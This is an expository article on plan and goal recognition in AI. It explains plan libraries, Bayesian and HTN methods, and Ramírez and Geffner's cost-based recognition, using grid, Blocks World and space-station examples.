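# Plan recognition and goal explanation: inferring an agent's goals from its actions, and explaining them without observations

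## Two questions about an agent's goal

Plan recognition is the task of inferring an agent's hidden goal and plan from its observed actions. In 1978, Schmidt and colleagues wrote that a program should take in a sequence of actions, "infer the goal pursued by the actor", and organise the actions into a plan (quoted in *Models of Intervention*). Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, mention dialogue systems that must work out what a user intends and security systems that must reason about an adversary's goals. Goal explanation is the separate task of explaining why an agent acts, or why it has a goal at all, in terms of its goals, beliefs and preferences. Many methods for it use no observed actions.

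Suppose a delivery robot is crossing a warehouse floor. A visitor sees it roll down an aisle and turn left, and asks what its goal is. He has to infer the answer from the robot's movements. An engineer who has the robot's program open asks why it acts as it does. She already has access to the goal, or to something that determines it, such as a formula for scoring outcomes that the program is designed to maximise. If the robot is a BDI agent (a program built from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions), she can read the goal directly from its memory, even before the robot has moved.

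The engineer still needs information about the goal. She takes it from the program, where it can also be wrong. Her copy of the code may be a version behind the one on the robot, or a variable named "destination" may have no effect on where the robot drives. Freedman and Zilberstein write in *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition* that an observer, like the visitor, has to build a model of the agent because it does not know what the agent knows or thinks, and that recognition would be easier with that knowledge. They also let an observer question the agent directly. A visitor who does that is no longer watching and is doing something close to the engineer's job. The term "observation" more commonly has a narrower meaning, which is an action of the agent, or an effect of one, that the observer has seen.

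### Planning problems and the cost of a plan

Both tasks take their vocabulary from automated planning, the field that builds programs that decide what to do. The actor is the agent whose goal is in question, and the observer is the person or program trying to infer that goal. A goal is a condition the actor is trying to bring about, and a plan is a sequence of actions that achieves a goal from a given starting state.

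Most of the formal work uses classical planning, which simplifies the world a good deal. As Rosa, Honorio and colleagues (2026) set out in *Planning as Goal Recognition*, every action has exactly one outcome, the state is fully visible, and nothing changes except through the actions in the plan. The usual notation comes from STRIPS, a problem solver that the Stanford Research Institute built around 1970. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, write a planning problem as ⟨F, I, A, G⟩:

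- F is the set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the robot is in bay 3".
- I is the initial state, the facts that are true at the start.
- A is the set of actions. Each action a has preconditions Pre(a), which must be true before the actor can take it, and effects of two kinds: facts Add(a) that it makes true and facts Del(a) that it makes false.
- G is the goal, a set of facts that must be true at the end.

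The actor can take an action a in a state s if every fact in Pre(a) holds in s. The action removes the facts in Del(a), then adds those in Add(a), and leaves all others unchanged, so the next state is (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a). A plan for G is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ that the actor can take in order, after which every fact in G is true.

Each action a also has a cost c(a) of zero or more, and the cost of a plan π is the sum over its actions, c(π) = c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ). A plan is optimal if no other plan for the same goal has a lower cost. When every action costs 1, the cost of a plan is its length, and the optimal plans are the shortest ones. Costs matter to an observer as well as to the planner. Ramírez and Geffner treat them as information about behaviour, since a rational agent should avoid plans that cost more than necessary.

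The facts and the actions, with their effects and costs, make up a domain model. It describes what can happen but not the actor's goal, so the visitor and the engineer could share the same model. When outcomes are uncertain, a fixed sequence of actions may not be enough. The actor then needs a policy, a rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

*Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) describes the two changes that turn a planning problem into a recognition problem: a set of candidate goals replaces the single goal, and a sequence of observations is added to the input. The observer must then infer which goal the agent is pursuing, whereas a planner is given the goal and must find a way to reach it.

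### Two senses of "explanation"

Researchers on plan recognition say that a goal explains the observations in the way that a disease explains symptoms. This form of reasoning is abduction, inference from data to a hypothesis that would account for them. Charles Sanders Peirce was the first to treat it as distinct from deduction and induction. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a review of relevant work in philosophy and psychology, gives Peirce's scheme: someone observes a surprising fact C; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that A is true.

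The scheme has a gap, because many hypotheses could each make C a matter of course. Josephson and Josephson closed it by adding a comparison: H explains the data, no other hypothesis explains them as well, so H is probably true. Philosophers call this version inference to the best explanation. In the visitor's case, the robot rolled down the aisle and turned left, as it would if it were heading for bay 3. No other bay explains the turn as well, so the robot is probably heading for bay 3. This conclusion may be false even if his observations are accurate, because he may have left the right bay off his list or misjudged how well another one fits.

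Writers disagree about whether planning, like plan recognition, is abductive. Ramírez and Geffner call plan recognition "planning in reverse" and consider both abductive, since a planner adopts a plan to account for a goal and an observer adopts a goal to account for part of a plan. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) applies the term only to recognition. It describes the planner as constructing a valid sequence of actions and the recogniser as looking for the hypothesis that best explains the evidence so far. The narrower use seems more helpful here, because a planner can run its plan through the domain model to check that it reaches the goal, while an observer with a hypothesis about another agent's goal can only wait for more actions.

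"Explains" is also harder to define than it looks. One possible definition is logical entailment: a plan explains an action if carrying out the plan would guarantee the action. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, shows that this definition fails even in a simple case. An observer knows of a plan to get food by buying it at a supermarket, and hears that the agent is walking to the A&P on Franklin Street. The plan entails a trip to some supermarket, but not to that one, and it doesn't entail walking rather than driving. To repair the entailment, the observer must be free to add assumptions ("the agent is walking"), but if almost any assumption is allowed, an explanation can assume the action it was meant to explain. Kautz describes a proposed remedy, which gives each assumption a penalty and selects the explanation with the lowest total penalty, but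 he notes that nobody had a principled way to set the penalties. Later methods mostly require something weaker than entailment, for instance that the observations fit an optimal plan for the goal.

In explainable AI, which tries to make the decisions of AI systems intelligible to people, an explanation answers someone's question. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, hold that an explanation must answer some question about the system to be useful to its recipient, whom they call the explainee. They sort these questions into three groups: what and why; why not and what if; and how to get a better outcome. When the system is a planner, the explainee typically asks about a plan that already exists. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) treats "why this plan?" as shorthand for "why this plan as opposed to all the others?", and also covers the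 case where the planner finds no plan and the explainee wants to know why.

*Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that carries out a military mission and is then debriefed by a supervisor. The supervisor asks about particular choices, and the robot answers from records it made during the mission of which alternatives it considered, which it selected, and why. Nobody has to guess the goal, because the robot received its instructions at the start. The difficulty lies in keeping the right records and putting them into terms a person can follow.

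"Why" is ambiguous, and Miller borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two of its meanings. It can mean "how come?", which calls for an account of a process, or "what for?", which calls for a reason. Planets are round because of physics, not for any purpose, whereas ball bearings are round because a designer had a use for round ones. The engineer could ask either question about the left turn. A trace of the motor commands would answer "how come?", while a goal explanation answers "what for?".

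The two tasks look alike because they share a word and can end in the same sentence. The visitor and the engineer might both say, "It turned left because it is going to bay 3." The visitor infers the goal from the turn, while the engineer starts from the goal and uses it to explain the turn. If neither had seen the turn, the visitor would have lost support for his claim about the goal, but the engineer would have lost only an occasion to mention it. The visitor is mistaken if the robot was heading for bay 5. The engineer can be right that the robot was heading for bay 3 and still be mistaken about why it turned, if it swerved to avoid a pallet.

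The standards for a good explanation differ too. A recogniser succeeds if it returns the most probable goal. Miller interprets the psychology research as showing that the most likely explanation is not always the best one for a person, that people want only one or two of the many causes, and that they ask why one thing happened instead of some particular other thing. A probability of 0.8 for bay 3 would be a good output from a recogniser but a poor reply to someone who wants to know why the robot did not go straight on.

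The literature does not always distinguish the two senses. Freedman and Zilberstein give "why is the agent doing this?" as the basic question of intent recognition, but someone seeking an explanation could equally ask it. They also use "explanation" for a plan or policy that resembles the observed actions and justifies the recogniser's choice of hypothesis. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) says that earlier work explained goal recognition by answering "what goal is the agent trying to achieve?", which is the recognition task itself. The paper instead addresses how to justify the recogniser's answer to people.

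The confusion reflects some real overlap between the two questions. Miller distinguishes the reasoning that finds an event's causes from the resulting explanation and from the conversation that conveys it, and he places abduction in the reasoning. Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020), in *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, complain that discussions of explainable AI pay little attention to abduction. Their criticism is fair when the explainer does not already know the causes. An engineer whose robot runs on a large trained network, with no goal written anywhere she can read, has to form hypotheses about its goal much as the visitor does, though she can test them against the network's internals as well as its behaviour.

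### A grid with three candidate goals

We can compare methods on one small example. The robot moves on an open 5-by-5 grid, starting at (0,0) in the south-west corner. The first coordinate counts cells to the east and the second counts cells to the north. The candidate goals are A at (4,0), B at (0,4) and C at (4,4).

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | B | · | · | · | C |
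| **3** | · | · | · | · | · |
| **2** | · | · | · | · | · |
| **1** | · | · | · | · | · |
| **0** | Start | · | · | · | A |

As a planning problem, the grid has 25 facts, one for each cell the robot could be in, and exactly one is true at any time. Each action moves the robot one cell north, south, east or west and has a cost of 1. For example, the move east from (1,2) has at(1,2) as its precondition, adds at(2,2) and deletes at(1,2). The grid has no walls inside it, and no move leads off its edge, so there are 80 possible moves.

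The only optimal plan for A is four moves east, with a cost of 4. The only optimal plan for B is four moves north, also with a cost of 4. An optimal plan for C has a cost of 8 and consists of four moves east and four moves north in any order, so C has 70 optimal plans. Every goal also has longer plans. For example, a robot that goes one cell north, four east and one south reaches A at a cost of 6, so that sequence is a valid but suboptimal plan for A.

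The observer knows the grid, the starting cell, the moves and their costs, and the three candidate goals. The robot's program has one of the three as its goal.

### Activity, goal and plan recognition

Three related tasks have similar names. Activity recognition turns raw data, such as video or accelerometer readings, into labels for what an agent is currently doing. Goal recognition usually starts from such labels and returns the goal that best explains them, or a probability for each candidate goal. Plan recognition, as Van-Horenbeke and Peer (2021) define it in *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, returns the goal together with the past and future actions that lead to it. On the grid, activity recognition would turn a camera image into "moved east", goal recognition would choose among A, B and C, and plan recognition would also give the route. For C, it would have to choose from at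 least 70 routes.

The boundaries between action, goal and plan recognition are not sharp. In an example from Van-Horenbeke and Peer, "go to bakery" is an action for someone whose goal is to get bread, but a goal for someone who is just leaving the house, so the same software can count as action recognition or goal recognition depending on the level at which one describes the behaviour. Researchers also use the terms loosely. Rosa and colleagues treat goal, plan and intention recognition as interchangeable, and *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) notes that "plan recognition" has come to cover the whole family, including work that infers a goal without producing a plan.

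## Matching observed actions to a library of plans

A plan library is a collection of goals, each broken down into the steps agents usually take to achieve it. To recognise a plan, an observer looks for entries that contain the actions seen so far. *Generalized Plan Recognition* (Kautz and Allen, 1986) formulated this as finding the smallest set of top-level actions that accounts for everything observed, and later work started from that formulation.

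Kautz worked this out in first-order logic in his 1991 account. His library is a hierarchy with two kinds of link. An "is a" link connects a specific action to a general one (making spaghetti is a way of making noodles), and a "has part" link connects a plan to its steps (making a pasta dish includes making noodles). At the top are End events, which an agent does for their own sake and not as a step in something else. Recognition means working back from the observed actions to the End events behind them. One of his examples has four:

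| End event | Steps |
|---|---|
| Go hiking | go to the woods |
| Hunt | get a gun, go to the woods |
| Rob a bank | get a gun, go to the bank |
| Cash a cheque | go to the bank |

Suppose the observer sees someone get a gun. Two entries contain that step, but strictly speaking nothing follows yet. The library states that hunters get guns, which doesn't imply that a person who gets a gun is hunting, or is doing anything else on the list. Kautz fills the gap by assuming that the library is complete. Any action that is not an End event must be a step in some larger plan, and the library lists every plan it could belong to. For the gun, the assumption is:

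GetGun(x) → [∃y: Hunt(y) and x is a step of y] or [∃y: RobBank(y) and x is a step of y]

"This person is hunting or robbing a bank" now follows by ordinary deduction, and the observer can stop there without picking one.

Next the person goes to the bank. By the same reasoning, this is part of either a robbery or cashing a cheque. The two observations could still belong to separate plans, a hunting trip and cashing a cheque. Kautz excludes this by assuming that there are no more End events than necessary. The observer first assumes that there are no End events, then at most one, then at most two, and keeps the first assumption that is consistent with the library and the observations. Here one End event is enough, and only the robbery contains both steps, so the observer infers a robbery. If the observer then learns that the person is not robbing the bank, no single End event explains both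 observations, and the conclusion changes to hunting and cashing a cheque.

Completeness also applies to the "is a" links. In Kautz's cooking library, the only sauces are marinara, Alfredo and pesto, so a cook who is making a sauce and has no cream must be making marinara or pesto. Adding an entry to the library can invalidate such conclusions. For example, the library implies that no pasta dish is a meat dish, but this would no longer hold if someone added meat ravioli.

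The method can separate plans that an agent pursues at the same time. In another of Kautz's examples, a computer user copies the file "foo" to "bar", copies "jack" to "sprat", and deletes "foo". The library has two plans that involve copying: renaming a file by copying it and deleting the original, and modifying a file safely by backing it up, editing the original and deleting the backup. Deleting "foo" fits neither plan for "jack", so it must belong with the first copy. Since "foo" is the original and not the backup, the user is renaming it to "bar". The task involving "jack" could still be either plan. In the worst case, the number of consistent ways to group the actions grows as 2ⁿ with the number of observations n. Kautz suggests assigning each new action to the most recently active plan that it fits, which keeps the number of hypotheses roughly proportional to n.

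### Adding probabilities

Kautz's observer would accuse a person with a gun and an errand at the bank of robbery, because one plan is fewer than two. Charniak and Goldman (1991), in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, choose between explanations by probability instead. Their rules take a knowledge base of facts about the world and construct a Bayesian network, a graph of variables with probabilities that link them. Evaluating the network gives the most probable plans. They developed the approach further in a 1993 article. For a hypothesis H about the agent's plans and observations o, it rests on Bayes' rule:

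P(H | o) = P(o | H) P(H) / Σ P(o | H′) P(H′)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses H′. The prior P(H) is how probable the hypothesis was before the observer saw anything.

Suppose, for example, that on a given day one person in 1,000 hunts, one in 50 cashes a cheque and one in a million robs a bank, and that hunting and cashing cheques are independent. The chance that someone does both is 1 in 50,000, twenty times the chance of a robbery. If those are the only two explanations, and each would certainly produce both observations, the probability of robbery is about 5%.

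Goldman, Geib and Miller (1999) point out in *A New Model of Plan Recognition* that Bayesian inference still favours explanations with fewer plans when the competing hypotheses are equally likely. Each extra plan multiplies an explanation's probability by another prior below 1, so one plan is a more probable explanation than two unless it is much rarer. Kautz accepts that probabilities capture something his theory cannot, and adds that nothing in his theory conflicts with using them. His reservation was that a language that can describe infinitely many plans is hard to combine in practice with a network that needs a variable for each plan.

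*The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition* (Huber, Durfee and Wellman, 1994) describes how to convert plans that an agent can execute automatically into a network for the observer, before the observer has seen any action. The plans' structure carries over well, but someone must supply the probabilities separately, because a program for carrying out a plan need not record how often agents choose it. Huber and colleagues suggest using expert judgement, counts from past runs, or equal probabilities where nothing better is available.

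### Evidence from actions that did not occur

Goldman, Geib and Miller start from how an agent carries out plans, and reason backwards from there. Their example is an operator on a space station, whose library has three goals:

- More power: open panel 1 and start generator B, or open panel 2 and shut off two experiments.
- More oxygen: open panel 1, start generator B and then start the oxygen generator, or open panel 3 and seal off the science module.
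- A higher temperature: check the temperature and then raise the thermostat.

The operator first adopts a set of goals and a method for each. These determine a pending set, the actions whose preceding steps are complete. She picks one pending action and carries it out, which removes it from the set and may add others it makes possible, and then she picks again. The model needs the probabilities that she adopts a given goal, chooses a particular method for it, and picks a particular pending action. In the worked examples, each goal has a prior of 0.5, and she picks methods and pending actions at random.

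Suppose she opens panel 1 and starts generator B. Both steps serve power and oxygen equally well. She then turns to the temperature, and the oxygen generator stays off:

| Actions seen so far | P(wants more power) | P(wants more oxygen) |
|---|---|---|
| open panel 1, start generator B | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| … then check the temperature | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| … then raise the thermostat | 0.83 | 0.31 |

The rows add up to more than 1 because she may want both. Neither of the last two actions involves power or oxygen, so the probabilities change only because of what she has not done. When the generator starts, she is as likely to want power and warmth as oxygen and warmth. If she wants power and warmth, the temperature check is now the only action pending, and she takes it with probability 1. If she wants oxygen and warmth, the oxygen generator is pending too, and she chooses the temperature check with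 probability 1/2. The thermostat gives another factor of 1/2, so after both actions the power explanation is four times as probable as the oxygen one.

Earlier methods could not draw this inference. According to Goldman and colleagues, the systems of Kautz and Allen and of Charniak and Goldman could omit an action or represent it as never happening, but could not represent that it had not happened yet. The inference depends on the observer seeing every action. If the operator had started the oxygen generator out of sight, the same calculation would have misled the observer. The inference also depends on the rule for picking actions, since an operator who always leaves the oxygen generator until last would look like one who doesn't want oxygen.

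The pending set also handles interleaved plans without any special mechanism, because it can hold actions from different plans at once. If the operator opens panel 1 and then checks the temperature, no single goal explains both actions. The model assigns a probability of 1 to the goal of a higher temperature and 0.66 each to the power and oxygen goals. It also predicts the next action, assigning a probability of 0.47 each to starting generator B and raising the thermostat.

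Goldman and colleagues wanted to build assistants that act as well as watch. Such an assistant has to track what its own actions complete without treating them as evidence of what the agent wants. Suppose action a belongs to plans p and q, and b belongs only to p. After seeing a, the assistant gives each plan a probability of 0.67. If the agent then does b, p becomes certain and q falls to 0.33. If the assistant does b for the agent, both plans stay at 0.67, but b is now complete, so the next step in p becomes pending and the assistant should expect it.

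### Plans that are not in the library

None of these methods can recognise a plan that is not in the library. Kautz calls this a serious limitation, though he adds that one might treat understanding new plans as a kind of learning rather than recognition.

An observer can infer the wrong goal when the agent follows a plan that isn't in the library. Suppose the library for the grid in the previous section contains only the optimal plans for A, B and C, with one unordered entry for all 70 routes to C. If the robot moves east, its move matches the plans for A and C, and if it then moves north, only C remains. But suppose the robot is heading for A by a detour of one cell north, four east and one south. The north move matches B and C, and the first east move leaves only C. The observer therefore wrongly infers C after each of the four east moves, and when the robot turns south, no entry matches.

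Kautz proposes handling simple mistakes by adding an End event called "Error" that can account for any single action. On the grid, this makes the problem worse. C plus one error (the south move) takes two End events, while A plus two errors (north and south) takes three, so the observer would still answer C even with the robot standing on A. The library lists moves but not where they lead, so it doesn't show that a move south cancels a move north.

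The observer could add the detour to the library, but a longer detour is always possible. Kautz considered building plans from the preconditions and effects of actions, as a planner does, but rejected this because the number of possible plans would be infinite. Later recognisers do build plans this way, using a planner to generate one for each candidate goal when it is needed.

A library remains useful where people follow set procedures. Goldman and colleagues were thinking of crisis management in industrial plants, and Huber and colleagues modelled soldiers on reconnaissance, whose training prescribes who moves and who keeps watch. A library can also include steps that nobody knows how to derive. *Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a medical treatment that is known to work but whose causal mechanism is hard to model. A planner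 that has only preconditions and effects would have no basis for proposing the treatment.

### Hierarchical task networks

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning keeps the library and adds the effects of actions. It divides tasks into compound tasks, such as making soup, and primitive ones, such as picking up an onion. A method replaces a compound task with subtasks, which may be only partly ordered, and the planner applies methods until only primitive tasks are left. These are actions with preconditions and effects, and it must be possible to carry them out in sequence from the starting state. Methods can be recursive, so a short library can describe routes of any length. For example, a method can replace "move from A to C" with "move from A to B, then drive from B to C". The planner still cannot insert actions from outside the hierarchy.

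Höller and colleagues turn recognition into a single HTN planning problem. They add a top-level task that the planner can replace with any of the candidate goals, and they force the plan to include the observed actions in order. They then take the goal the planner selects as the agent's goal. They tested this on two collections of plans. Blaylock and Allen's earlier Monroe collection covers emergency management and has nearly 2,000 distinct goals. Höller and colleagues built the other collection, Kitchen. It has more than 1,000 combinations of starters, main dishes and desserts, many of which begin with the same steps.

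In Monroe, the recogniser identified the full goal in about 86% of the solved cases when it had observed almost the whole plan. Much of the shortfall came from the goal of providing heat to a particular person. The agent does this by supplying electricity to the person's location and turning on the heating there, and neither step specifies the person. If two people are at the location, even observing every action doesn't reveal which of them the agent is helping.

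The recogniser returns one goal and no measure of confidence. Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, replace this with a probability for each goal, based on a model of how a goal leads to observations in three stages:

1. The agent breaks its goal down into primitive actions. It chooses a method m for a compound task X with probability P(m | X) = exp(−βc(m)) / Σ exp(−βc(m′)), where c(m) is the method's cost, the sum covers all the methods for X, and a larger β means a stronger preference for cheap methods.
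2. The agent puts the actions in order by choosing at random, at each step, among those it can currently carry out. This is close to the pending set of Goldman and colleagues.
3. The agent carries out some unknown number of the actions, and the observer sees all or some of them.

The probability of the observations given a goal is a sum over every possible breakdown and ordering, which has too many terms to compute. Zhang and colleagues approximate it by dividing the probability of the best plan that includes the observations by the probability of the best plan without that requirement. In practice, an HTN planner supplies both plans, but it looks for the lowest-cost plan, which is not always the most probable.

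The ratio corrects a flaw in the earlier method. Suppose goal 1 has plans that cost 4 and 6, goal 2 has one plan that costs 7, and the observations fit only the plans that cost 6 and 7. The earlier recogniser ranks goal 1 higher because 6 is less than 7. But an agent with goal 1 would have had to pass over its cheaper plan, while an agent with goal 2 would be acting as expected. The ratio penalises goal 1 for the gap between 4 and 6, and can therefore rank goal 2 higher.

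Zhang and colleagues compared the two on both collections, and ranked at most five candidate goals per case. These are the percentages correct in Kitchen when the observer sees every action up to a given point in the plan:

| Share of the plan observed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Höller and colleagues, single answer | 6.0 | 32.6 | 80.9 | 91.5 |
| Three-stage model, top answer | 10.5 | 44.0 | 75.5 | 80.3 |
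| Three-stage model, goal among top three | 19.8 | 71.8 | 97.4 | 96.3 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the top-three results, but these give their model three guesses against the other system's one. When each gives one answer, which is a fairer comparison, the new model is better early in the plan and worse later. With a fifth of the actions missing, its early lead nearly disappears, and at the 80% mark it gets 66% right against the other system's 86%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the late deficit to the test plans being cost-optimal, which suits a method that looks for low-cost plans. That explanation is doubtful for Kitchen, because Höller and colleagues generated its plans with a planner that they say may return suboptimal ones.

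In Monroe, after a tenth of the plan, the new model's top three goals included the right one in 65% of cases, compared with 30% for the earlier recogniser. Both reached 100% by three tenths of the plan. Zhang and colleagues had excluded problems that took the earlier recogniser more than 500 seconds. The new model is slower, taking 24 seconds per Kitchen case compared with the earlier recogniser's 5. It seems most useful to an assistant that has to act early and can prepare for several possibilities.

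In theory, the framework should also tolerate actions unrelated to the goal, because a stray action lowers a goal's probability without reducing it to zero. Zhang and colleagues altered one Kitchen case, in which a cook makes spaghetti carbonara, to show how the earlier recogniser handles such actions. When they added a step in which the cook pours milk into a second pan, the recogniser identified vanilla pudding as a second goal. When the extra step put spaghetti into a third pan, it found no plan. They could not run the same test on their own method because they had no planner that could insert actions from outside the hierarchy.

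## Planning for each candidate goal

Kautz had objected that a planner could build infinitely many plans. In 2009, Ramírez and Geffner avoided this problem by considering only the optimal plans for each candidate goal. A planner can find these on demand, so the observer has to supply a domain model and a list of candidate goals, but no plan library. In *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning*, Meneguzzi and Pereira point out that such a method has to assume optimal behaviour, because otherwise there would be no limit on the number of plans to consider.

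### The formal problem

Ramírez and Geffner write a recognition problem as T = ⟨P, 𝒢, O⟩:

- P = ⟨F, I, A⟩ is a planning problem without its goal.
- 𝒢 is the set of candidate goals.
- O = o₁, …, oₘ is the sequence of actions that the observer saw.

A plan satisfies O if it contains the observed actions in the same order, with any number of other actions before, between or after them. This allows for an observer who misses some of the actions. Formally, there must be a strictly increasing function f from positions in O to positions in the plan, such that the action at position f(j) is oⱼ. For example, the plan a, b, c, d, e, a satisfies the observations b, d, a but not b, d, c, because no c comes after d.

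The solution is the set 𝒢* of all candidate goals that have at least one optimal plan satisfying O. On the grid, observing a single move east leaves A and C as candidates. The lowest-cost route to B that includes the move has a cost of 6, whereas an optimal plan for B has a cost of 4, so B is eliminated. The method filters the candidates but does not estimate whether A or C is more likely.

The observer can adapt the domain model to what he can see. If he learns a fact instead of an action ("the robot is in bay 3"), he adds a dummy action with that fact as both precondition and effect, and treats the dummy action as observed. If he did not see an action that he would certainly have noticed, he can delete it from the model. This uses missing actions more crudely than the pending sets of Goldman and colleagues. Deleting an action also rules it out for the rest of the plan, so deletion suits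 a completed run better than one still in progress.

### Turning observations into goals

A planner takes goals as input and has no place for observations. Ramírez and Geffner therefore rewrite the problem so that each observation becomes an extra goal:

1. For each observed action a, add a new fact pₐ, which is false at the start.
2. Add a copy of the action a. The copy has the same preconditions and effects as the original, but it also makes pₐ true.
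3. If b is the observation immediately before a, make p_b a precondition of the copy of a. The planner can then account for the observations only in the order in which they occurred.
4. For each candidate goal G, form an extended goal G′, which consists of G and all the new facts.

If the same action occurs twice in O, the second occurrence gets its own name and fact. No action deletes the new facts. Every plan for G′ in the rewritten problem then corresponds to a plan for G that satisfies O in the original problem.

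The planner works out the lowest cost of achieving G and the lowest cost of achieving G′. Theorem 7 of the 2009 paper says that G belongs to 𝒢* if and only if

c*(G) = c*(G′)

Any plan for G′ is also a plan for G, so the second cost cannot be lower than the first. The two are equal exactly when some optimal plan for G contains all the observations.

Suppose the robot on the grid moves one cell east and then one cell north. With both moves added as extra goals, the shortest plans for reaching A and B each grow from 4 moves to 6, because the robot has to come back south to reach A and back west to reach B. The shortest plan for reaching C stays at 8 moves, so C is the only remaining candidate.

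Computing the second cost takes less work than solving a full planning problem. The planner only has to check whether a plan for G′ exists at cost c*(G), so it can abandon any partial plan that is bound to exceed that cost.

### Which word is the agent building?

Ramírez and Geffner illustrate the method with Blocks World, a standard test problem in which a robot hand stacks blocks. Six lettered blocks start in one tower, which reads S, T, A, R, E, Y from top to bottom. The hand holds one block at a time. Moving a block takes two actions, lifting it and putting it down. The candidate goals are towers that spell "year", "yeast" and "tray".

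The observer sees the hand take T off A, later take R off E, and later still pick up T from the table. According to Ramírez and Geffner, each candidate word takes 14 actions to build when the planner ignores the observations. When the planner treats the observations as extra goals, "year" and "yeast" take more than 14 actions while "tray" still takes 14, so the agent must be building "tray".

The third observation distinguishes the candidate goals. The agent has to take T off A and R off E to reach the lower blocks, whichever word it is building. "Year" contains no T, so the agent has no reason to touch that block again. In "yeast", T is at the bottom, so the agent can put it on the table once and leave it there. In "tray", T goes on top of the tower, so the agent has to pick it up a second time.

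The figure of 14 for "tray" appears to be a mistake. From this starting tower, T, A and R must each move twice and S and E once, for a total of eight moves, or 16 actions. The answer does not change, because a 16-action plan for "tray" contains all three observed actions, while plans for the other two words still need extra actions.

### Exact answers and quick approximations

Finding optimal plans is slow, so Ramírez and Geffner also tried two approximations. One uses FF, a fast planner that returns good but not necessarily optimal plans. They changed FF so that, where it has a choice, it picks steps that account for observations, and they kept the goals whose plans account for the most observations. The other does no search. It computes a relaxed plan for each goal, which is a plan for a simplified world where actions never delete facts. In such a world, a robot would still be in every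 cell it had visited. The method keeps the goals whose relaxed plans include the most observed actions.

In the Blocks World example, the modified planner finds plans for "year" and "yeast" that account for two of the three observations, and a plan for "tray" that accounts for all three, so it gives the right answer. The relaxed plans rule out none of the words.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the methods on more than 2,000 problems in four domains. For each problem, they took an optimal plan for a hidden goal and showed the recogniser a random selection of its actions. These are average results with 30% of the actions observed:

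| Domain | Candidate goals | Goals left by exact method | Time, exact method | Time, relaxed plans | Agreement between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling words with blocks | 20.3 | 3.7 | 1,247 s | 0.34 s | 74% |
| Walking through a network of rooms | 11.3 | 1.3 | 2,120 s | 0.55 s | 100% |
| Collecting keys on a grid | 6.5 | 1.2 | 131 s | 0.10 s | 98% |
| Delivering packages | 10.0 | 1.3 | 1,854 s | 0.26 s | 89% |

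Agreement is the number of goals that both methods keep, divided by the number that at least one of them keeps. Relaxed plans are more than a thousand times faster than the exact method in all four domains, and outside the blocks domain they keep much the same goals. In the blocks domain, the goals are words that share letters, so plans for different words share many actions. With only a tenth of the plan observed, even the exact method keeps about 10 of the 20 words as possible goals.

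The exact method could not wrongly exclude the hidden goal in these tests, because the observed actions always came from an optimal plan for that goal, so it was in 𝒢* by definition. The tests measure how many wrong goals the method excludes when the agent behaves exactly as the method assumes.

### From a filter to probabilities

The 2009 method discards the correct goal if the robot makes even one unnecessary move, because no optimal plan for that goal contains the move. At the end of their paper, Ramírez and Geffner suggested weighting each goal by the extra cost of including the observations, c*(G′) − c*(G), instead of requiring the extra cost to be zero.

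On the grid, this weight would not separate A from C after one move east, because the extra cost is zero for both. Yet the move is stronger evidence for A. A robot heading for A has to start east unless it takes a detour, while a robot heading for C could just as well have started north. The following year, Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* captured this difference by changing the comparison to one between the lowest-cost plan that contains the observations and the lowest-cost plan that does not. The second plan may contain some of the observed actions, but not the whole sequence in order.

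They assume that the probability of seeing O, or of not seeing it, falls exponentially with the cost of the corresponding plan:

P(O | G) = α exp(−β cost(G with O))

P(not O | G) = α exp(−β cost(G without O))

The two probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes α and gives the likelihood

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β[cost(G with O) − cost(G without O)]))

When the two costs are equal, the likelihood is 1/2. It rises above 1/2 if leaving out the observations would make the agent's plan more costly, and reaches 1 if every plan for G contains them. The positive constant β sets how strongly the agent prefers low-cost plans. When β is close to 0, all the likelihoods are close to 1/2 and the observations hardly matter. When β is large, even a small difference in cost moves the likelihood close to 0 or 1. Bayes' rule then combines each goal's likelihood with its prior probability to give its posterior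 probability, P(G | O).

The 2010 paper also simplifies the rewriting step by not copying actions. Each observed action instead gets an extra effect that makes a new fact for that observation true. For every observation after the first, this effect occurs only if the previous observation's fact is already true. The last observation's fact therefore becomes true exactly when the plan has satisfied all of O. The planner solves one problem where this fact must be true at the end and another where it must be false. Both are ordinary planning problems, so any classical planner can be used without modification.

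### Posterior probabilities on the grid

Let β = 1 and give each of the three goals a prior of 1/3. The robot moves one cell east:

| Goal | Cost with the move | Cost without it | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

To reach A without the first move east, the robot has to go north, east four times and then south, which takes 6 moves. The likelihoods add up to 1.50, and dividing each by this total gives the posteriors. The 2009 method would have kept A and C and treated them alike.

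The same calculation gives these posteriors for longer sequences:

| Moves observed, in order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 east | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 4 east | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| 4 east, 1 north | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| 1 north, 4 east | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
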